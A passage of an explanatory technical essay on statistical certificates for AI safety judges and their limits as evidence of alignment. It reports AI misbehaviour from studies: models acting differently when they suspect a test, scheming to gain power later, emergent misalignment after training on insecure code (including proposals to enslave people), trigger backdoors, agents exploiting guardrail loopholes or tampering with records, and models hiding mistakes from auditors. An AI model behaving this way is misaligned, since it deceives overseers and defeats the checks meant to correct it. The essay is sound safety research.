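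Better formulas also help held-out tests. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends using the binomial distribution directly to find the largest error rate at which a fixed classifier would have at least a 5% chance of making no more errors than were observed. The same calculation works for a classifier identified by a codeword of $B$ bits, with 5% replaced by $5\% \times 2^{-B}$. The table gives the resulting margins in percentage points.

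| Formula | Held-out test | Training examples, 91-bit codeword |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 4.3 | 20.4 |
| Binary KL | 3.4 | 18.2 |
| Exact binomial | 2.3 | 17.7 |

The binary KL margin here is 18.2 points rather than 18.8 because it leaves out the $2+\sqrt{2n}$ factor, which makes a PAC-Bayes bound slightly looser than the Occam bound. Eamaz and Soltanalian's certificates for quantised language models also avoid this factor.

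A better formula is unlikely to close the remaining gap of about 15 points. Langford describes the binomial test bound as "essentially, perfectly tight". He also proves that the Occam bound is nearly the best possible bound that uses only the number of examples, the number of errors, the codeword's share of the prior and the confidence level. For any values of these, he constructs a learning problem in which the bound fails almost as often as the confidence level permits. A substantially tighter bound would require a shorter codeword or more information about the problem.

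### How much data must a test withhold?

Withholding examples for a test can greatly increase a classifier's error. Langford notes that, for some combinations of task and algorithm, training on the withheld examples as well would reduce the error from 50% to zero.

The Hoeffding formulas show how many examples a test needs. Suppose the judge's measured error would be the same either way. Withholding $m$ of the $n$ examples then gives a smaller margin than a $B$-bit codeword whenever

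$$\frac{m}{n} > \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{B\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. At 95% confidence, it is 4.5% for a 91-bit codeword, or 36 of Egida's 792 training examples, and 30% for a 10-bit codeword. A certificate on the training data is therefore attractive when the change is extremely short, such as a choice among a thousand prompts written in advance, but much less so when it takes even 100 bits.

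With the exact binomial formula, a test needs even fewer examples. If a judge makes 5 errors on 30 held-out examples, its error is at most 32% with 95% confidence, which is lower than all five LoRA-GT certificates on Egida. An unlucky sample with 7 errors would raise the limit to 39%, about the same as the weakest of those certificates.

Lamb and colleagues compared their certificates with a held-out test, withholding between 0.1% and 50% of the training data and using the binary KL formula for the test. The certificates were tighter when little data was withheld, by up to 27 points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation, but 1% of Egida's training set is only 8 examples. The test gave the tighter guarantee once about 10% of the data was withheld on Egida (79 examples) and OpenAI Moderation (134 examples), and once about 1% was withheld on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two guarantees were always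 within 3 points of each other.

They conclude that their method helps most when labels are scarce. Their results support this only for developers who can't hold out even a hundred examples. For everyone else, the held-out test did better in the experiment, even on the smallest benchmark.

Earlier comparisons had mixed results. Langford trained decision trees on a range of standard datasets and compared a test on 20% of the data with an Occam bound on all of it. His codeword recorded the sequence of choices the learning algorithm made. The Occam bound was sometimes better on the smaller datasets, and it was never vacuous. However, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) note in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* that he also found test bounds to beat PAC-Bayes bounds on datasets of about 145 examples.

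Foong and colleagues compared PAC-Bayes bounds with held-out tests under conditions meant to favour PAC-Bayes. They generated 80,000 artificial classification tasks, each with a single input feature and between 30 and 60 examples. They then trained neural networks to act as learning algorithms on these tasks, each designed to make one particular bound as small as possible. The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than the bound from a held-out test using the binary KL formula. However, a test using the exact binomial formula, with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% for testing, gave a tighter bound than all of them.

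The classifier behind that guarantee had trained on only 12 of the 30 examples, and its true error was about twice that of the PAC-Bayes classifier with the same split. The test therefore gave the tighter guarantee to the less accurate model, so the conflict between a tight guarantee and a low error is not limited to codebook bounds. A test avoids most of that conflict once there are a few hundred examples. The experiment's tasks were also far simpler than judging the safety of text.

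An unmodified judge is another useful comparison when labels are scarce. If its developers never used the 792 examples, all 792 can serve as a test, with a margin of at most 4.3 points. With a measured error below about 32%, it would have a better guarantee than any of the fine-tuned judges on Egida.

### Choosing among many judges

A developer usually trains many versions of a classifier and keeps the best. If all the versions are evaluated on the same test set, the guarantee must account for that selection. With 792 test examples, picking the best of 1,000 versions raises the Hoeffding margin from 4.3 to 7.9 percentage points, and picking the best of a million raises it to 10.3.

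This is the Occam bound again, with a codeword just long enough to name one of the candidates. The 91-bit codeword has a larger margin because it covers a far larger set of possible judges, which lets training search among them using the same examples. Unlike a simple test, it also lets the developer keep adjusting judges in response to the same data, as long as the codeword records every choice.

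Lamb and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing among nine LoRA-GT settings for the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard. Under the certificate rule, they chose the setting with the tightest certificate. Under the validation rule, they withheld 10% of the training data and chose the setting with the lowest error on the withheld data. Average test error across the four benchmarks was similar, at 21.7% for the certificate rule and 20.9% for the validation rule.

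The largest difference was on Egida, where the certificate rule chose a judge with a test error of 20.4% and the validation rule chose one with 16.8%. The gap is seven test examples and could be chance. The first judge had the lower certificate, 39.4% against 56.8%, which the paper counts as an advantage of choosing by certificate. But the 79 withheld examples also give a guarantee. If the second judge's error on them was about 17%, then even after allowing for the choice among nine, its true error is at most about 33%, which is below both certificates.

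### Does the codeword explain anything?

A test result depends only on the number of errors and the number of examples. Lamb and colleagues found that judges whose descriptions differed a thousandfold in length had similar held-out limits if their errors were similar. They regard this as a weakness, because the test does not show which kinds of fine-tuning generalise. Their certificates, by contrast, followed description length closely, and ordering the types of fine-tuning by either one gave the same result in 39 of 40 cases.

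This agreement is weak evidence about generalisation, because description length is part of the formula for the certificate. A better test would compare each judge's description length with its generalisation gap, the difference between its training and test errors. The reported test errors suggest caution, since LoRA had by far the longest descriptions and the lowest test error for every judge on every benchmark. LoRA's generalisation gap may still have been larger than LoRA-GT's, but if so, its lower training error more than offset the difference.

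The codeword shows that a small change can be enough to adapt a capable judge. On BeaverTails, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard came within 2.1 points of LoRA's test error with one 2-bit number per layer. Apart from certification, this might help a developer store thousands of customised judges in little space.

The developer can also combine both kinds of guarantee. In *Combining Train Set and Test Set Bounds*, Langford (2002) proved a theorem for merging any bound computed on training data with any bound computed on test data. A simpler way is to compute each bound at 97.5% confidence and use the smaller, which holds with 95% confidence. For a judge with an 80-bit change and a hundred spare labels, the test bound will nearly always be the smaller.

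## What can and cannot be concluded about alignment?

Here, an aligned AI system is one that pursues what its developers intend, including in situations unlike those it trained on. A valid certificate only limits, with a stated probability, one model's average measured loss on examples from one distribution. To conclude that the model is aligned, a developer would also have to know that deployment resembles the sample, that the model doesn't fail disastrously in rare cases, that the labels reflect what people care about, and that the model would behave the same way outside a test.

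### When deployment differs from the sample

Suppose 0.5% of the certified requests are in Swahili, and a safety judge gets all of them wrong. Its error rate could still be below 1%. If the developer then launches the product in Kenya and 40% of requests are in Swahili, the error rate rises to at least 40%. In general, if no kind of input becomes more than $w$ times as common, the error rate can grow by at most a factor of $w$. Here $w$ is 80, so a certified error rate of 1% guarantees only that the new rate is at most 80%. If some of the new inputs never occurred under the old distribution, no finite $w$ exists.

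Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave a bound that doesn't need such a ratio. Let $\mathcal D$ be the certified distribution and $\mathcal D'$ the deployment distribution. For every classifier $h$ in a class,

$$L_{\mathcal D'}(h) \le L_{\mathcal D}(h) + \Delta + \lambda.$$

The divergence term $\Delta$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the pair disagrees on $\mathcal D$ and how often it disagrees on $\mathcal D'$. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest total error on the two distributions that any single classifier achieves, and $h^*$ is the classifier that achieves it. The proof bounds the error of $h$ on the deployment distribution $\mathcal D'$ by comparing $h$ with $h^*$, since $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on $\mathcal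 D'$ is at most $\Delta$ higher than their disagreement rate on $\mathcal D$, which is at most the sum of their error rates on $\mathcal D$.

Suppose two lines through the mango square disagree about 2% of the mangoes in Groningen and 30% of those at another market. Then $\Delta$ is at least 28 points, so for a line with a certified error of 5%, the upper bound on its error at the new market is at least 33%. To estimate $\Delta$, the shopper needs mangoes from the new market, but they can be unlabelled. Estimating $\lambda$ takes labelled mangoes, and without them the shopper has to assume that some line works well at both markets.

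The divergence term is manageable when the classifiers are straight lines, but not when they are large neural networks. $\Delta$ is 100 points if the class contains two classifiers that agree on every input from the certified distribution and disagree on every input in deployment. A flexible enough class contains such a pair whenever inputs from the two distributions can be told apart.

### Rare harms

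If a model makes no errors on $n$ held-out examples, its error rate is below $p$ with 95% confidence once $n$ reaches $(\ln 20)/p$. If the developer trained on the same examples and the model has a $B$-bit codeword, $n$ must reach $(B\ln 2 + \ln 20)/p$. The table gives both values of $n$, with a 100-bit codeword for the second.

| Error rate to certify | Held-out examples | Training examples, 100-bit codeword |
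|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 720,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 72 million |

One observed error raises the 30,000 to about 47,000. For comparison, if a judge with a 91-bit codeword classified all 300,567 BeaverTails training examples correctly, its certified error rate would be about 1 in 4,500.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may not be low enough. A system that handles a million requests a day could fail 100 times a day at that rate. Attackers can also retry. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 1 in 10,000, someone who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and real attackers don't pick their attempts at random.

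A developer can reduce the number of examples needed by testing on the kinds of requests where failures are likely. Suppose dangerous requests make up 1% of traffic, and the system handles 300 held-out dangerous requests without a failure. Its failure rate on such requests is then below 1%, so they cause failures in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests overall. This takes 300 labelled examples instead of 30,000. However, the developer needs some other reason to believe that ordinary requests never cause the same harm, and the figure no longer holds if dangerous requests become more common.

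### What the label measures

A certificate limits how often a model disagrees with the labels. If the labels are wrong on 5% of examples, a judge certified to disagree with them on at most 20% could be wrong on up to 25%. A developer can estimate the labels' error rate by having experts recheck a random subset, as long as the experts can tell the right answer.

Training can make this error worse, because it reinforces whatever earns a good label. If a model learns which mistakes reviewers overlook, it will make more of them and its measured error will fall. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) expects careless human feedback to teach advanced systems to look more aligned than they are, because it rewards them for it. Automatic checks have a similar weakness. A certificate for a model trained with verifiable rewards covers how often its programs pass the tests, including when they pass for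 the wrong reason.

### Why training behaviour leaves the goal open

Two models that behave identically on every input from the certified distribution have the same population risk under every loss, even if they behave differently on other inputs. A bound on that risk therefore can't distinguish between them, however tight it is and however many examples the developer collects.

Carlsmith gives the example of a model that developers reward for collecting gold coins. If coins are the only round gold objects in training, a model whose goal is to collect round gold objects earns the same reward as one whose goal is to collect coins. Langosco and colleagues produced a case of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by training an agent on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent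 often ran past it to the end. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so it had kept its skills but was using them for something the designers hadn't intended.

A certificate for the CoinRun agent on the original levels would have been correct. Putting the coin in random places in a few per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. This is encouraging, because the agent could have learned many stranger rules from those levels. But the designers had to think of moving the coin, because they couldn't have learned from the agent's score on the original levels that anything was wrong.

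Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selection of questions unrelated to code. In some answers, it proposed that AI systems should enslave people. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the training requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, even though the model was learning to write the same kind of code.

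This can happen even when the codeword is short. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later produced the effect with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, the lowest rank LoRA allows. A few bits can alter behaviour on nearly every input, just as adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction.

### Models that recognise tests

Some models write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions across 26 evaluations fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore be absent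 when a model believes that its actions are real.

Suppose a model misbehaves on 5% of the requests it classifies as deployment and on none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 90% of tests correctly, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.5%. However many test examples a developer used to certify that figure, the rate in deployment could still be ten times higher. This would not contradict the theorem, which assumes that tests and deployment requests come from the same distribution. A model that can distinguish tests from deployment is evidence that Ben-David and colleagues' $\Delta$ is large, because a flexible class can then contain two models that agree in every test and disagree in deployment.

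People disagree about how reliably current models recognise tests. An evaluation builder argues in *Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* (2026) that frontier models are not especially aware of being evaluated, and that people sometimes mistake other behaviour for consistent awareness. If models' guesses about whether they are being tested are mostly unrelated to the truth, their behaviour in tests is closer to their behaviour in deployment. A developer who wants to rely on test results still has to show that the guesses of the model in question are this unreliable.

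### Does counting goals predict scheming?

Since a model's behaviour in training doesn't determine its goal, some researchers have tried to predict the goal by counting the goals that fit the behaviour, or by comparing how many bits it takes to specify each one. Carlsmith applies these methods to schemers, models that perform well in training to gain power later for themselves or other AI systems. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human level, understands its situation and was trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks.

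In the strict form of the counting argument, very different goals can lead to scheming. A model that wants as many paperclips, as many staples or as much happiness as possible over all time has a reason to do well in training if this will bring it power later. A model that isn't scheming needs a goal much closer to what training rewards. There are therefore more schemers than non-schemers among the models that score well, and, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith gives more weight to a hazy version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless something about training works against it.

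The strict argument works only if each goal is about equally likely. Suppose instead that training favours simple goals as a prior based on codewords does, giving a goal with a $b$-bit description a weight of $2^{-b}$. A thousand schemer goals of 30 bits each then have about the same total weight as one non-schemer goal of 20 bits, because ten extra bits reduce a goal's weight by a factor of 1,024.

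A related argument is that training may favour simpler models because they leave more parameters for earning reward. Many different goals could lead a model to scheme, so a schemer's goal can be simpler than the one its developers intended. Carlsmith thinks a simpler goal would free up very few parameters. A capable model has to understand what its developers want even if it doesn't share that aim, so sharing it only takes the extra parameters needed to point to a concept the model already has. If the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, a code can assign each one a 50-bit label. At one parameter per bit, a label would take up 50 parameters, or one in 20 billion of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

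Scheming also requires extra computation, because a schemer must work out that it should play along in training and keep checking whether to stop. Carlsmith supposes that the first task takes 10 of the 10,000 serial steps a model can perform, or 0.1% of its computation. Even on a generous estimate, a simpler goal saves only 0.0001% of the parameters. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs this saving. But he has no way to convert between parameters and computation, and he describes the comparison as a toy calculation.

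Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the whole approach. They argue that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that neural networks never generalise. Their example is adding two numbers below 10,000. Trained networks do generalise to new additions, and in one experiment the network was trained on just 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A function could in principle assign any of 19,999 sums to each pair, so nearly all the functions that fit those 992 give wrong answers on the rest. The fraction with more than 50% accuracy is too small for standard software to compute.

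This happens even though networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to fit their training data and fail on new examples. These networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on new data, even though it passed close to many of the bad solutions.

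The best objection to the parody is that it counts functions when it should count parameter settings. Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the essay makes a basic mathematical mistake about simplicity priors, and other commenters pointed out that simple functions correspond to more settings of the parameters. Suppose a model is a string of 100 bits. A function that takes 20 bits to specify leaves 80 bits free, so $2^{80}$ strings produce it. A function that takes 90 bits leaves 10 free, so only $2^{10}$ strings produce it. The simple function therefore has $2^{70}$ times as many strings, and counting strings gives the correct prediction that networks will often generalise.

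The corrected argument depends on the total weight that training gives schemers, rather than on there being more kinds of them, and nobody has measured that weight. The choice of what to count can change the answer even in simple geometry, as a May 2026 essay, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates with Bertrand's paradox. The chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random within the circle. The essay still treats counting arguments as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how developers train models.

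Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody can't support a figure that low, since refuting an argument for scheming isn't evidence against scheming. A schemer also isn't overfitting in the ordinary sense, because it can pursue one goal consistently in training and in deployment. They do offer some direct evidence, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly. A schemer, by contrast, must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. But networks can learn such cues. In one experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to a particular trigger, and it showed broad misalignment only when the prompt contained that trigger. Because they had trained the model to respond to the trigger, the result shows that the behaviour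 is possible, but not that it is likely to arise by itself.

The Occam bound can't settle the dispute, because the weights it gives to models needn't match the probability that training produces each one. The bound also changes little when a model's goal changes. With a million examples, a model with a 100-bit codeword has a margin of 0.60 percentage points. Adding 50 bits to specify a different goal raises the margin to 0.73 points.

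### Bounding harm with a posterior over theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes limiting an agent's actions without first working out its goals. Before each action, a separate system estimates an upper limit on the probability of harm and blocks the action if the limit is too high. The system keeps a list of theories about how the world works, gives each a prior probability, and uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities as observations arrive. Each theory predicts how likely the proposed action is to cause harm, but nobody knows which theory is true.

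The mixture distribution helps here. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $P(\tau^*)$ its prior probability, and $M(D)$ the probability that the mixture of all the theories gives to the data $D$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{1}{P(\tau^*\mid D)} = \frac{1}{P(\tau^*)}\cdot\frac{M(D)}{P_{\tau^*}(D)}.$$

The last ratio starts at 1. If the true theory generates the data, the ratio's expected next value is never more than its current value, whatever the data so far. The chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$. The observations don't need to be independent.

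The system can therefore ignore theories whose posterior probability has become too small. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta P(\tau^*)$, the true theory stays on the list at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. While it is on the list, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability that any listed theory predicts.

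Suppose three theories started with equal prior probabilities and now have posterior probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. For a proposed action, they predict harm with probabilities of 0.1%, 2% and 60%. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be just below 1.7%, so the system drops the third theory and the limit is 2%. For 99% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.33%, so the system keeps the third theory and the limit rises to 60%. Averaging the predictions over the posterior would give an estimate of 0.9%, but that estimate would have no guarantee.

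Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game in which an agent chooses among ten options at each of up to 25 steps. One of 1,024 hidden patterns determines the average rewards, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it allowed frequent explosions and usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing one. At intermediate values, it performed similarly to averaging over the posterior. With equal priors on 1,024 patterns, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.005%, so the more permissive settings lacked that guarantee.

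A limit on the risk of each action also allows risk to accumulate across actions. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. Even a guardrail that was given the true pattern allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10%.

The most serious objection is to the assumption that the true theory is on the list. A programmer can ensure this for a game with 1,024 patterns, but nobody can write down a complete theory of the world in which a language model acts, let alone give it a prior probability large enough to be useful. If the true theory had a 20-bit codeword and a prior probability of $2^{-20}$, the system would need an $\alpha$ of about 1 in 21 million for 95% confidence, and a single far-fetched theory above that level could block a harmless action. Bengio and colleagues also prove a result for independent observations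 that doesn't require choosing $\alpha$, but it holds only after enough observations, and the theorem doesn't give the number needed.

Rare harms are difficult for this method too. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 independent observations include no harm. If that happens, the odds of a theory that puts the rate at 1 in a million, relative to the true theory, rise by a factor of 2.7.

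Faulty records are another problem, for which Bengio and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. The theories "this variable records whether harm occurred" and "this variable shows whatever the recording system writes down" make the same predictions until the recording system fails, so no earlier data can separate them. If $\alpha$ is small enough, both probably stay on the list until then. If tampering with the records counts as a harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering.

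A real system would also have to approximate the posterior with a neural network, and the theorem doesn't cover errors in that approximation. Bengio and colleagues list this among six open problems, along with limiting overcaution and finding the dangerous theories quickly enough. They ask how to ensure that the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate.

### Keeping guarantees current

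Developers can respond to some of these problems by widening the certified distribution to include long conversations or, as Lamb and colleagues did with Egida, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The certificate then covers these in the proportions sampled. It doesn't cover an attacker who studies the finished system and invents something new, because that attacker chooses the distribution after the developer has issued the certificate.

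After a change, the developer can test the model again on a fresh labelled sample, but repeated certificates need a correction. With no observed errors, certifying once that the error rate is at most 1%, with 95% confidence, takes 300 examples. If a developer issues a certificate every week for a year and wants 95% confidence that all 52 hold, each takes about 700 examples. For verifiable rewards, Zhu and colleagues exclude environments that shift between training and deployment, such as live tools that change while the model is using them.

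With continuous monitoring, an auditor doesn't have to fix the number of examples in advance. Suppose the auditor reviews random outputs from live traffic and wants an alarm if the error rate rises above 1%. The auditor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 5 after each mistake, and multiplies it by 0.96 (more exactly, 0.95/0.99) after each correct output. As long as the chance of a mistake stays at or below 1%, the score doesn't grow in expectation. The same inequality that applies to the true theory's posterior then shows that the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if outputs depend on earlier ones. The auditor can therefore check the score after every output and sound the alarm at 20.

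If the error rate rises to 5%, the alarm takes an average of about 70 to 110 reviewed outputs to go off, including roughly four to six mistakes. Detection is much slower for rarer failures. An equivalent test for a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 would take an average of 7,400 to 11,400 reviewed outputs.

Auditing live traffic also makes tests harder for the model to recognise, because it is handling real requests and the auditor chooses afterwards which ones to review. The auditor must still recognise a bad output, and a model good at hiding its mistakes could keep the score low. Even a fast alarm comes too late for irreversible harm, so the developer has to block the action beforehand or not give the system the power to take it.
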